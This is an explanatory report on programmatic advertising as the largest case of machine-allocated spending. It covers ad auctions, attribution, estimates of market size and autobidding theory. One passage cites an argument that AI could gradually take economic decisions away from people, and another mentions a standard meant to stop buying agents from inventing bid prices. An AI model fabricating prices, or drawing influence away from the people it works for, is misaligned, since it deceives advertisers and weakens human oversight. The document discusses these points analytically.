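# Programmatic advertising as the largest existing case of machine-allocated spending

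## How an automated advertising purchase works

In programmatic advertising, software buys and sells ad space. Each time a person opens a web page or app with room for an ad, computers auction that space, and the winning ad appears while the rest of the page is still loading. US internet advertising revenue was $294.6 billion in 2025, according to the annual *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body. Trade writers disagree on whether "programmatic" includes search and social media ads, which companies such as Google and Meta sell through their own systems, or only ads on other sites and apps (the open web).

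In machine-allocated spending, people set a goal and a budget, and software chooses the individual purchases. In advertising, that software usually belongs to the company that sells the ad space, so the same company chooses the advertiser's purchases and supplies them.

A small online shoe shop might have $10,000 a month for advertising and be willing to spend an average of $40 on ads per sale. If the software spends the whole budget and hits that average, the shop gets 250 sales a month from its ads. The shop has not specified who should see the ads, when, or how much each viewer is worth.

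### A search ad, from page load to payment

The shop opens an account with Google, writes an ad, picks the keyword "boots" and adds code to its website that reports each sale to Google. It then enters its two numbers. Google works from a daily budget, so $10,000 a month becomes about $329 a day. Under the rules in Google's *About spending limits*, a campaign can spend up to twice that, or $658, on a busy day, as long as the month's bill stays within 30.4 times the daily budget. If clicks cost more than the limit, Google covers the difference.

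The $40 target is less strict than the budget. Google's *About Target CPA bidding* (CPA stands for cost per action) describes it as an average the software tries to hold, so one sale costing $70 and another costing $10 would be on target. If the target is very low, the software passes up clicks that could have led to sales.

When someone searches Google for "leather boots", the system follows the steps described in Google's *The ad auction*. It collects the ads whose keywords match the search, then drops those that are ineligible, such as ads aimed at another country, and those that fall below a minimum standard. It orders the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the context of the search and other factors. The highest bidder can therefore lose to an advertiser with a better ad.

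Google's software, rather than anyone at the shop, sets the shop's bid in this auction. It estimates how likely this person is to buy after clicking, using the device, the location, the time of day, the exact wording of the search and many other signals. If the estimate is 5%, a click is worth about $2 at $40 a sale. (The actual formula also contains a multiplier that the software adjusts as the campaign runs.) The keyword "boots" also matches a search for "boot repairs", an example from Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. If only one such searcher in 200 would buy shoes, that click is worth 20 cents. A person who sets one bid for the keyword pays the same for both clicks.

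The results page loads with the shop's ad on it, which counts as an impression, or one showing of one ad to one person. The impression costs the shop nothing, because search advertisers typically pay only when someone clicks, as the British government explained in a submission to the OECD's *Competition in Digital Advertising Markets* (2020). If the searcher clicks, the shop pays the least that would have kept it ahead of the ad ranked below, which Google notes is sometimes far less than the bid. The shop might pay $1.40 on its $2 bid, for example. This rule is related to the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the runner-up's bid. If the visitor buys a pair of boots, code on the shop's website reports the sale, and the software uses that report in its estimates when later searches start new auctions.

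### The social media route

A person scrolling through Facebook or Instagram has not asked for boots, so Meta, which owns both, has to predict who might want them. That prediction depends on the advertiser's stated goal. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of ways to measure Facebook advertising, reports that if the shop picks sales, Facebook looks across all its users for people likely to buy.

An auction then takes place among all the ads aimed at the person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

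Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user does what the advertiser wants. Suppose the shop's bid is $40 for a sale and the user has a one in 1,000 chance of buying shoes. Multiplying the two gives 4 cents. A furniture seller's bid is $100, but the chance of a furniture sale is one in 5,000, which gives 2 cents. If the quality scores are equal, the shop wins, even though its bid is less than half the furniture seller's. *Close Enough?* describes the price as the minimum needed to win, here about 2 cents.

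Meta can optimize for one event and charge for another. Meta's *Bidding overview* gives an example in which the software looks for people likely to install an app while the advertiser pays by the impression. If the shop pays this way, it pays its 2 cents whether or not the user buys anything. It depends on Meta's prediction for its $40 average and has little to check that prediction against. Imana and colleagues write that Meta's machine learning controls all the quantities in the formula, and under the usual arrangement, where the advertiser sets a budget and Meta does the bidding, Meta does not report the individual bids or what each user cost.

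### The open web and its chain of tools

Newspapers, forums, games and other publishers outside the platforms compete with one another, in real time, to sell their space. Advertisers and publishers both rely on intermediaries for this, according to the CMA's *Appendix M*, part of a 2020 study by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. A purchase by the shoe shop would go roughly like this:

1. A reader opens a newspaper article. The newspaper's ad server, the software that manages the sale and display of its ads, finds an empty slot on the page.
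2. The newspaper's selling tool (in the trade, a supply-side platform) offers the slot through an exchange, a marketplace that auctions ad space as pages load.
3. The exchange sends details of the page and the reader to many buying tools (demand-side platforms), each of which works for a number of advertisers.
4. The shop's buying tool compares the reader with the shop's campaign and returns a bid, or returns nothing.
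5. The exchange ranks the bids. The newspaper's ad server makes the final selection, and the ad appears.
6. The shop's money travels back along the chain to the newspaper, less a fee for each service on the way.

On the advertiser's side, fees pay for agency planning, the technology that makes the purchase, audience targeting and bid tuning, according to the CMA's *Appendix R fees in the adtech stack*.

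Many of these auctions follow the first-price rule, under which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Google moved its exchange to this rule in 2019, according to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at the company. If the shop's tool bids 1.2 cents for the newspaper slot and the next bid is 0.8 cents, the shop pays 1.2 cents, whereas in a second-price auction it would pay 0.8. Under the first-price rule, a buyer who bids an impression's full value gains nothing by winning, so the buying tool has to work out both what the slot is worth and how far below that it can safely bid.

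### What counts as a sale

Each route ends in a conversion, the action the advertiser wants. This is a sale for the shop, but it might be a sign-up or a phone call for another advertiser. The advertiser chooses which actions count as conversions, and the software optimises only for those.

Attribution is the rule a platform uses to credit a conversion to an ad. For example, a platform might credit an ad with any purchase made within seven days after someone clicks it. This doesn't show that the ad caused the purchase, because some people who clicked would have bought anyway. An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad.

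Suppose the shop spends $10,000 on ads and Google credits them with 250 sales, which meets the shop's target of $40 per sale. If 150 of those customers would have bought anyway, the ads caused only 100 sales, at a cost of $100 each, but the account still shows the campaign as on target.

Estimating the incremental number requires withholding the ad from a random group of people (a holdout group) and counting what they buy. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from Meta, describes how the company does this. Users in the holdout group go through the normal auction, but just before display the system removes the ad under test and shows the next-best ad instead. Meta then compares all purchases in the two groups, without using an attribution rule. Its more familiar A/B tests, which compare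 two versions of a campaign, have no holdout group and count attributed conversions. The shop can learn from them which version is credited with more sales, but not whether either version adds any.

### Automating the transaction and automating the decision

In a purchase, software can automate the transaction by carrying out an order that a person has already specified, or it can automate the decision by choosing what to buy.

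Facebook IQ's *Understanding Liquidity* (2019), a paper for advertisers, compares traditional ad exchanges with Facebook's own system and favours the latter. Its example is a media planner who wants to show a banner of a certain size to mothers of teenagers for no more than $10 per thousand impressions. On a traditional exchange, the planner sets the audience, format and maximum price, and the machine finds slots that fit. Facebook advised advertisers to specify less and let the system explore.

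The line between human and machine choice is somewhat blurred. The CMA's *Appendix H2* treats the real-time decision to buy each impression as the defining feature of programmatic buying, so even under the planner's order, the machine accepts or rejects impressions thousands of times. But those decisions follow from the planner's instructions, whereas the shoe shop's campaign has no such instructions and the software itself estimates what each person is worth. Both purchases count as programmatic, so the term gives little information about who made the choice.

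Advertisers have handed decisions to software one at a time, starting with the bid. Google's *Target CPA bidding* distinguishes Enhanced CPC, an intermediate step that adjusted bids a person had entered, from target-cost bidding, which generates the bids itself. The audience came next. An advertiser on Meta can still enter an age range or a gender, but in the automated setting Meta may treat it as a suggestion. Meta's software also chooses where the ad runs, such as in the Facebook feed or between Instagram stories, unless the advertiser restricts the placement. Software can also divide the budget among the parts of a campaign. Our shop might once have assigned $6,000 to ads for boots and $4,000 to ads for sandals; with a single budget for the whole campaign, the software moves the money between them as results come in.

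Writing the ad is the latest step to be automated. *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press overview, reports that Google's tools now write ad text from the advertiser's website, refresh it at least every 48 hours, and run it only when they predict that it will outperform the advertiser's own text. PPC Land observes that in Meta's automated campaigns, media buyers no longer control audience research, placement testing or budget allocation, which used to be most of their job.

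This also gives people who study human influence over the economy a reason to look at advertising. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economic decisions, such as where to invest, which supplier to use and what to spend money on, could gradually pass to AI, and that people could lose influence over the economy without an abrupt takeover. They judge that people have delegated few of these decisions so far. Ad buying is a narrow part of the economy, and the shoe shop still decides what to sell and how much to spend, but delegation in ad buying is old, routine and large enough to study.

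### From keyword bids to buying agents

In the 2000s, search advertisers typically set a bid by hand for each keyword. Some wrote simple rules, such as raising a bid by a fixed percentage whenever the ad appeared in too few searches. Few had time to revisit every keyword, so they updated bids on their best-selling keywords and left the rest alone. On the open web, the ad exchanges of the late 2000s made it possible to auction impressions one at a time. This automated the transaction, but people still made most of the buying decisions.

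Machine-learned bidding spread during the 2010s. According to Google, more than 80% of its advertisers were using some form of automated bidding by spring 2021. Claims of full autonomy predate the current excitement about AI. Rijo traces them to Adgorithms, a company founded in 2010, which marketed its product Albert as the first fully autonomous AI marketing platform and listed on a London exchange in 2015.

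The large platforms then combined these pieces into campaigns automated from end to end. Google opened Performance Max to all advertisers in late 2021. A single Performance Max campaign runs across search, YouTube, Gmail and Google's other ad space, and the software divides the budget among them. Meta followed in August 2022 with Advantage+ shopping campaigns, which began as a separate product but have since become part of its ordinary campaign setup. According to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, a campaign now counts as Advantage+ only while its audience, placement and budget are all automated. Under the timetable in Meta's *advantage plus campaign experience for sales and app* (2025), outside software could no longer create the old, separate campaign type from early 2026.

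Manual controls have been disappearing elsewhere. Rijo reports that Microsoft was due to remove the maximum price per click field from new campaigns with automated bidding on 1 October 2026, and that OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new ads in ChatGPT in August 2026.

Performance Max and Advantage+ each spend money inside one company's system, so the shoe shop still has to decide how much goes to Google and how much to Meta. Buying agents could take over that choice too. These AI programs find ad space, set up the campaign and adjust it across several platforms with little supervision. In October 2025 a group of advertising technology companies launched the Ad Context Protocol, a common language for such agents, and the IAB's technical arm followed with a rival set of standards in early 2026. The IAB's April 2026 report described agent buying as in early tests, with most of the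 progress in agencies' internal operations. A version of the IAB standards from 30 July 2026 added a field that records where a price came from, meant to stop agents from inventing bid prices when they have no market data.

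## Market statistics: how much spending machines allocate

Industry bodies, research companies and media agencies regularly publish figures on advertising spending. They break spending down by channel, such as search or television, and sometimes by whether software handled the sale. They don't separate purchases chosen by software from those chosen by people, so a total for machine-allocated spending has to be estimated from related figures: the programmatic share, the number of advertisers who use automated bidding, and Meta's revenue from campaigns automated from end to end.

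### Why the programmatic share is 55% or 90%

The IAB classes as programmatic $162.4 billion, or 55%, of the $294.6 billion that US internet advertising earned in 2025. In *Programmatic is driving growth in worldwide display ad spending*, written in 2025, the research company EMARKETER forecasts that programmatic will make up a much higher share, 90%, of the world's display spending in 2026.

Most of the gap comes from search. The IAB excludes search ads, which earned $114.2 billion, from its programmatic figure but includes them in its internet advertising total. This lowers the programmatic share to 55%, even though software auctions search ads too. Outside search, the IAB found only $18.0 billion of non-programmatic revenue. Excluding search from the total as well gives a share of 162.4 ÷ (162.4 + 18.0), or 90%, which matches EMARKETER's figure.

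The IAB counts social media advertising as programmatic. Its definition covers machine-based buying and selling in general, including exchanges, ad networks, private deals that software processes, and sellers' own self-serve platforms. Facebook's ad tool is one such platform. The revenue totals support this reading. Social media ads earned $117.7 billion, and all non-programmatic revenue outside search came to $18.0 billion, so the programmatic figure must include at least $99.7 billion from social media.

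EMARKETER's summary doesn't define "display." The term normally excludes search, and EMARKETER's forecasts have generally counted social media ads as display. The forecast growth is consistent with including social media. EMARKETER expected programmatic display spending to rise by nearly $50 billion in 2025 alone, while the IAB's numbers put all US programmatic revenue outside social media at $63 billion at most. EMARKETER also can't be using the IAB's definition of display, which covers banners, sponsorships and similar formats but not video. Display by that definition earned $81.6 billion in the US, half of what the IAB counts as programmatic.

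With the IAB's figures for 2025, the programmatic share of US internet advertising can be almost anything, depending on the definition:

| What counts as programmatic | Programmatic revenue | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sales, without search or social media | $45–63 billion | All internet advertising | 15–21% |
| Automated sales, without search (the IAB's definition) | $162.4 billion | All internet advertising | 55% |
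| Automated sales, without search | $162.4 billion | All except search | 90% |
| Automated sales, with all search | $276.6 billion | All internet advertising | 94% |

The top row is close to what trade writers mean when they use "programmatic" only for the open web, but it also includes streaming television and retailers' sites. The bottom row is slightly too high because the IAB's search category includes fees for improving a site's ranking in unpaid search results.

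All four rows classify spending by how the sale took place, so they can include purchases that people decided on. The IAB's definition includes "automated guaranteed" deals, in which the volume and price are fixed in advance. If an airline agrees with a newspaper on five million impressions at a set price and software delivers them, the whole amount counts as programmatic, although people made the purchase. The IAB does not separate these deals from purchases in which an algorithm picked the impressions and set the bids.

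Programmatic's share of spending is a poor measure of how much machines decide. Its share of US ad revenue outside search was 89% in 2021, 84% in 2023 and 90% in 2025, ending about where it started even though Performance Max and Advantage+ both arrived in that period. Most of the shift to programmatic came earlier. EMARKETER put it at 51.7% of worldwide display spending in 2014.

The IAB's figures are also partly estimates. The accounting firm PwC compiles them from what companies report about their own sales, without auditing the reports, and fills in conservative estimates for companies that don't take part. Ten companies earn 84.1% of the revenue, so the accuracy of the total depends heavily on the figures for a few large sellers.

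### Counting advertisers instead of dollars

Automated bidding is closer to machine allocation than programmatic selling is, because the software sets the price of each purchase. According to Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding*, a page for prospective customers, more than 80% of Google's advertisers use automated bidding. This is the best-known adoption figure, but Google was already giving it in 2021, so it doesn't show how much adoption has grown since then.

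Google's figure also counts advertisers, not dollars, so automated bidding could handle a small or a large share of spending. Suppose Google had 100 advertisers: 80 small shops that each spend $1,000 a month through automated bidding, and 20 large companies that each spend $50,000 a month with bids set by hand. Automated bidding would then account for 80% of advertisers but 7% of spending. If the 80 advertisers using automated bidding were the large companies and the other 20 were the small shops, it would account for more than 99% of spending.

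It's unclear whether the real figure is higher or lower. Large advertisers record more sales, which gives the software more data to learn from, but they can also afford their own bidding software or staff to set bids. One such advertiser, the travel company loveholidays, reported higher profit from Google's bidding than from its own system, according to Google's page. Spending by an advertiser's own algorithm is also machine-allocated, but a count of Google's tools would not include it.

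An advertiser can count as "using" automated bidding even if it automates only one campaign out of 20, or has the software optimize for clicks rather than sales.

Papers on auction theory sometimes give a similar number, that automated bidding handles 80% of online advertising traffic. The citation goes back to a 2020 piece by Dolan, and it is too weak to use in an estimate of machine-allocated spending. "Traffic" could mean auctions, impressions or clicks, and none of those converts into dollars without prices. A click on a lawyer's ad can cost many times as much as a click on an ad for a phone game. The 80% may also be the share of display ads sold by software, regardless of whether a person or a machine set the bids. EMARKETER's figures put that share somewhere between 52% and 90% in 2020, which is consistent with a number near 80%.

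### Meta's end-to-end campaigns

Meta has given a figure in dollars. Its Advantage+ campaigns passed an annual revenue rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). An annual rate scales up the revenue of a shorter period to a full year, so $75 billion a year corresponds to about $18.75 billion a quarter. Meta's advertising revenue in that quarter was $59.36 billion:

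$18.75 billion ÷ $59.36 billion = 31.6%

A little under a third of the money spent on Meta's ads went through end-to-end campaigns. The figure comes from Meta, which is promoting these campaigns and decides what counts toward it.

Advantage+'s share seems to be rising slowly. In the third quarter of 2025 the annual rate was $60 billion. Marketing Dive's *Meta AI bets supercharge marketing efficiency costs* describes that figure as covering Meta's end-to-end AI ad products "including the Advantage+ suite", so its scope may have been somewhat wider. The share of Meta's total revenue, which includes a small amount from outside advertising, rose from 29% to 31% in three quarters. Advantage+ would have gained about 75% of the $15 billion increase if it had grown only as fast as the rest of Meta.

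Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier. If Advantage+ kept its share of the total, its revenue would have been running at close to $80 billion a year, though that is an extrapolation.

Meta's software also helps allocate the other 68%. If the shoe shop restricts its ads to Instagram and automates everything else, its campaign no longer counts as Advantage+ and drops out of the $75 billion, but Meta's software still decides which Instagram users see the ads and how much to bid for each of them. In the same quarter, PPC Land reports, Meta introduced a system that uses language models to predict the best ad for each person instead of scoring every possible ad separately. Meta's finance chief described it as a change to the ads system, not as a feature of Advantage+.

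Machines therefore allocate at least 32% of spending on Meta, and possibly close to all of it, since Meta usually does the bidding.

### A low and a high estimate for the world

WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, has twice raised its forecast for growth in worldwide advertising revenue in 2026. In its *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026), published in June, it raised the figure from 7.1% to 8.9%, for a total of $1.3 trillion excluding US political ads. By December it expected 11%. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) reports that another forecaster, Madison and Wall, also forecasts 11% growth.

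*WPP Media прогнозирует рост мирового рекламного рынка на 8,5% в 2027 году* (2026), from the Russian trade site Sostav.ru, gives the December forecast by channel. Social media is expected to earn $453.9 billion in 2026, or 34.5% of all advertising revenue, which implies a total of about $1.32 trillion. Search is expected to earn $279.5 billion, including $9.8 billion from AI-generated search results. The forecast for commerce is $201.3 billion, a category that covers ads sold by retailers and by travel and financial companies, according to AdExchanger's *WPP Raises Its Ad Growth Forecast Thanks To The AI Boom*. The forecast for television is $174.7 billion, of which $61.1 billion is digital.

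The remaining channels are websites, apps, games, digital audio and digital billboards. A year earlier, WPP Media's *2025 Global End-of-Year Forecast* (2025) projected that digital advertising of all kinds would make up 83.7% of the 2026 total. That share of $1.32 trillion is $1.1 trillion, and subtracting the named channels leaves about $105 billion for these channels.

The share of each channel that software allocates is a matter of judgment. The percentages below are assumptions, chosen to be defensible at each end:

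| Channel | Revenue in 2026 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | $454 billion | 50%: $227 billion | 95%: $431 billion |
| Search | $280 billion | 50%: $140 billion | 90%: $252 billion |
| Commerce | $201 billion | 25%: $50 billion | 75%: $151 billion |
| Digital television | $61 billion | None | 50%: $31 billion |
| Other digital | $105 billion | 25%: $26 billion | 75%: $79 billion |
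| Total | | About $440 billion | About $940 billion |

Machines would then allocate between a third and just over 70% of the world's advertising revenue. Both figures include nothing for newspapers, radio, ordinary billboards or traditional television.

For social media, the low case starts from the 32% of Meta's revenue that comes from end-to-end campaigns and adds a modest amount for campaigns that automate only part of the work. This is probably too low, given how Meta's bidding works. The high case excludes 5% to account for advertisers who set their own bids or agree on purchases in advance. The IAB's figures support a high number because they imply that at least 85% of US social media revenue is programmatic, but they show only that the sales were automated.

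The estimate for search rests on less evidence. The low case assumes that Google's biggest spenders use automated bidding much less than its small ones, and the high case assumes that they use it somewhat more. The evidence for commerce is weaker still. Retailers sell many of their ads by auction, but advertisers can enter the bids by hand, so the range runs from a quarter to three quarters. Streaming television might be sold almost entirely through prearranged deals, so its low case is zero. Both cases also assume that the rest of the world, including China's large platforms, works roughly as Meta and Google do.

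Using WARC's forecast instead of WPP Media's changes the estimate far less than changing the assumptions about automation does. WARC, an advertising research company, expects global advertising spending of $1.34 trillion in 2026, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Its social media figure is $59 billion lower than WPP Media's, its search figure is $16 billion higher, and its figure for retailers' ads is almost the same as WPP Media's for commerce. Rijo (2026), in *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*, warns that the two companies use different baselines and definitions. With the same percentages, those three channels would contribute $396 billion in the low case and $793 billion in the high case using WARC's figures, compared with $417 billion and $834 billion using WPP Media's.

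The advertising group Dentsu estimates a much smaller market. Sostav.ru reports that Dentsu forecasts $828 billion of digital spending in 2027, less than the high case for 2026. Dentsu's and WPP Media's figures aren't directly comparable, because Dentsu counts what advertisers spend and WPP Media counts what sellers earn. In WPP Media's figures, the low case is 40% of digital revenue and the high case is 86%. Applying those percentages to Dentsu's digital total gives about $330 billion and $710 billion. Any dollar figure for machine-allocated spending should therefore be cited with the forecast it is based on.

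The low case requires only modest assumptions. WARC expects Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta to receive a combined $659.6 billion in 2026, or 59.7% of advertising spending outside China. If software allocated two thirds of that money and none of the spending elsewhere, the total would be about $440 billion. Better evidence would have to come from these three companies, because they know which bidding method each advertiser used and how much it spent.

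The machine-allocated share of ad spending would probably grow even if it stayed the same within each channel, because money is moving into the channels where it is highest. WARC expects social media, search and retail media to rise from 66.4% of worldwide ad spending in 2026 to 70% in 2028. WPP Media expects traditional television's ad revenue to fall by 6.9% in 2026.

### Is advertising the largest case?

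Trading algorithms handle far larger sums than advertising algorithms. Currency markets alone turn over trillions of dollars a day, and software places many of the orders. But trading exchanges one asset for another. A fund that buys $1 million of shares still owns about $1 million of shares. It can sell them a minute later, in which case turnover figures include the money twice. An advertiser that spends $1 million on impressions cannot sell them back. Only the costs of trading, such as fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, resemble spending, and they are a small fraction of turnover.

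Automated inventory ordering is a more serious rival to programmatic advertising. Large retailers use software to predict demand and reorder goods. Walmart alone spent more than $500 billion on the products it sold in its 2025 financial year, which is more than the low estimate for machine-allocated advertising worldwide. If software places most of the orders at large retailers, it allocates more money to inventory than to advertising.

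Stock-ordering software usually has less to decide than ad-buying software, however. A supermarket's staff choose which brands of soup to stock, find the suppliers and negotiate the prices, and the system then works out how many cans each store needs and when. Ad-buying software chooses individual impressions that no employee of the advertiser has looked at and decides how much to offer for each. Advertising may well be the largest case in which software chooses both what to buy and how much to offer, but it probably isn't the largest case of machine-allocated spending if deciding the quantity is enough to count as allocation.

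## Theory: how an algorithm turns a goal into bids

An advertiser gives the software a budget and a target, which the software has to turn into a separate bid for every impression. *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019), by Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta of Google, derives a formula for the best bids. Later papers analyze what happens when many such programs bid against one another.

### One multiplier for every bid

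Imagine that the software could see in advance every impression on offer during the month. Each has a price, p, and a value to the advertiser, v, which here is the predicted number of sales (a 5% chance of a sale counts as 0.05). The software picks the impressions that solve this problem:

Maximize total v, subject to

total p ≤ B

total v ≥ τ × total p

B is the budget, and τ is the target return, the least value the advertiser will accept per dollar spent. The shoe shop's average of $40 a sale is a target return of 1/40 of a sale per dollar.

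The solution uses two shadow prices, which measure how much value the campaign would gain from loosening each limit slightly. The budget's shadow price, μ, is the extra value from one more dollar of budget. The target's shadow price, λ, is the extra value from being allowed to miss the target by one sale. A limit that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero.

Buying an impression adds v to the total. It also uses up p dollars, which could have bought μp of value elsewhere. And it changes the room left under the target by v − τp, which is worth λ per unit. The purchase is worthwhile if the sum of these effects is not negative:

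v − μp + λ(v − τp) ≥ 0

Solving for the price gives

p ≤ v × (1 + λ) / (μ + λτ)

The fraction is the same for every impression, so the software needs to find only one number for the whole campaign.

The software has to bid before it knows the price. This doesn't matter in a second-price auction, because the winner pays the highest rival bid. If the software bids each impression's predicted value times a multiplier that is the same for every impression, it wins the impressions that cost less than its bid and loses the ones that cost more. Economists call this rule uniform bidding.

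When only the budget binds, the multiplier is 1/μ. When only the target binds, it is (1/τ) × (1 + 1/λ). For the shoe shop, this is always more than $40 a sale, because each sale bought for less than $40 lets the algorithm pay more than $40 for another and still meet the target.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that the formula is optimal only if the auction is truthful, meaning that a profit-maximizing bidder does best by bidding exactly what the impression is worth. In a truthful auction, a campaign with a budget and a target that uses the formula comes within four impressions of the best possible result and overshoots each limit by at most four. First-price auctions, which are common on the open web, are not truthful, and the best bid in them is a smaller fraction of the impression's value when competition is weak.

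### Finding the multiplier during the day

The shadow prices depend on impressions that haven't appeared yet. The software can estimate them from past data and then correct them as results arrive. In their survey of the field, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a simple method for a campaign with a budget. It divides the budget by the expected number of auctions, m, and after each auction it updates the shadow price:

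new μ = old μ + η × (amount paid − B/m), but never less than zero

The step size, η, sets how strongly the software reacts. If the shoe shop has $329 for the day and expects 10,000 auctions, it can spend an average of 3.3 cents per auction. A click that costs $1.40 raises μ and so lowers later bids. Each auction in which the shop pays nothing lowers μ slightly, and about 42 such auctions offset the click's effect. If the shop overspends in the morning, it bids less in the afternoon.

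If each auction's value and price are random draws from one unchanging distribution, the method's shortfall against a bidder with perfect foresight is guaranteed to grow only with the square root of the number of auctions. With 100 times as many auctions, the shortfall is ten times as large in total, or a tenth as large per auction. A similar method handles a budget and a target together. The guarantee fails if conditions can change arbitrarily, for example when a rival starts a sale at noon. The budget and the target also need some coordination because, according to the survey, separate control loops for them can perform badly and break the limits.

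### Why the average hides the last sale

Suppose that in one month the shoe shop could buy 175 sales, at three different prices. Each sale earns it $45 before advertising costs.

| Sales on offer | Ad cost per sale | Cost of the block | Average cost so far | Profit or loss on the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 | $2,000 | $20.00 | $2,500 profit |
| 50 | $40 | $2,000 | $26.67 | $250 profit |
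| 25 | $80 | $2,000 | $34.29 | $875 loss |

With a target of $40 and a budget of $10,000, the software buys everything. It spends $6,000 on 175 sales, an average of about $34, and meets both limits with room to spare. Neither limit binds, so both shadow prices are zero, and the formula puts no ceiling on the bid at all. (Theoretical models add a maximum multiplier for this reason.)

The shop makes a profit of $1,875 with all three blocks but would have made $2,750 with only the first two. To maximize profit, the software would bid $45 times the predicted number of sales, which wins every sale that costs less than $45 and no others. This rule limits the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next sale, while a target limits the average cost, which also includes the cheap sales already won.

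Lowering the target helps, but the right number is hard to guess. With a target of $30, the software still buys ten of the $80 sales, because $4,800 for 160 sales averages exactly $30. Its multiplier is $80, so it bids $4 a click for a searcher with a 5% chance of buying. To exclude the last block, the shop would have to enter $26.67, which it could work out only if it knew the price of each block. The shop can't tell from the $34 average in its account that some sales cost $80.

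The same problem arises when the shop divides its money between Google and Meta. If the last sale cost $80 on Google and $45 on Meta, the shop should move money to Meta, even if Meta's average cost is higher. According to the survey, an advertiser who sets only a target return for each channel can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible result. An advertiser who sets only a budget for each channel can achieve that result, but still has to learn the right budgets.

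A business that wants profit may still use a tool that maximizes sales. One explanation in the survey is that the people who run a company's advertising have different aims from those who fund it, so the funders set a volume goal and a limit on cost. Another is that a profit-maximizing bid reveals what a sale is worth to the advertiser. If the platform can raise its minimum prices after seeing the bids, the advertiser may prefer to set a target, which reveals less.

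### When every bidder is automated

Theorists measure a market's efficiency by comparing the total value advertisers receive with the most that a planner who knew every value could achieve. They convert each advertiser's value to dollars at its stated target and cap it at the advertiser's budget. By this measure, second-price auctions are fully efficient when every bidder maximizes profit. Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that when automated bidders maximize value instead, the total can fall to half of the best possible, but no lower.

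*Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers* (Deng, Mahdian and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of the argument for campaigns with only a target. It assumes that nobody bids below an impression's value. Each impression then goes either to the advertiser who values it most or to another advertiser who pays at least that highest value. Across all impressions, total value plus total payments must therefore be at least the best possible total value. The targets keep total payments from exceeding total value, so total value must be at least half of the best possible total.

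Suppose the shoe shop values a batch of boot searches at $100 and a batch of sofa searches at $2, while a furniture seller values the sofa searches at $99. Nobody else wants the boot searches, so the shop gets them free and has room under its target to overpay for the sofa searches. With a multiplier of 60, it bids $120 for them, which the furniture seller can't beat without missing its own target. The shop wins them for $99 and stays within its limit, because it has spent $99 for $102 of value. The total value is also $102, but it would have been $199 if the furniture seller had won the sofa searches. As with the $80 sale, a cheap purchase makes room for a bad one, but here the loss falls on another advertiser.

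In a first-price auction with uniform bids, the shop would pay its own bid for the boot searches too. It could then bid no more than $100 for boots and $2 for sofas, and the furniture seller would win the sofa searches. With uniform bids, targets and no budgets, first-price auctions are fully efficient. But nobody else wants the boot searches, so if the software can vary its multiplier, it will bid almost nothing on them and save its money for sofas. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) shows that worst-case efficiency is then again 50%. It is about 46% when some bidders maximize value and others maximize profit, and about 86% when all of them maximize profit.

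Budgets can make uniform bidding much worse. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) describes advertisers who each value the same contested impression at far more than their budget. Any multiplier high enough to win something cheaper would also win the contested impression and exceed the budget, so they win nothing. With ten advertisers, the total can fall to about a tenth of the best possible.

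The guarantee also changes when a page has several ad slots, as search results pages do. Search platforms typically use the generalized second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. Deng and colleagues found that this auction can lose nearly all the value if software can vary its multiplier, but only when the second slot gets almost no clicks compared with the first, which they consider unlikely in practice. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers product listings, where one retailer can win several slots at once. With uniform bidding, the bound of one half also holds there.

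These are worst cases, and an ordinary market could do much better. The survey describes simulations on artificial data in which first-price auctions produced the most total value, followed by the generalized second-price auction. A platform can also raise the guarantee by using estimates of advertisers' values to set minimum prices and adjust the ranking. If the estimates are never above an advertiser's true value and never more than 20% below it, the guarantee rises from 50% to 90%.

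### Do the bids settle down?

The efficiency results mostly describe an equilibrium, in which no bidder would gain by changing its software's multiplier. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if values are spread smoothly enough that ties almost never happen. Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, called that treatment incomplete and proved existence for second-price auctions with ties by allowing tied bidders to share an impression. Dütting and colleagues extended the result to shopping auctions in 2026.

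A market can have several equilibria with very different outcomes for the same advertiser. In an example from Li and Tang, one advertiser values two goods at $2 and $1, and a second values them at $1 and $2. If both bid twice their values, each wins the good it prefers. But if the first bids twice its values and the second bids only its values, the first can win both goods for $3, exactly what they are worth to it. The second wins nothing and can't win either good without missing its target. In Li and Tang's simulations, advertisers fairly often won nothing in one equilibrium and a significant amount in another.

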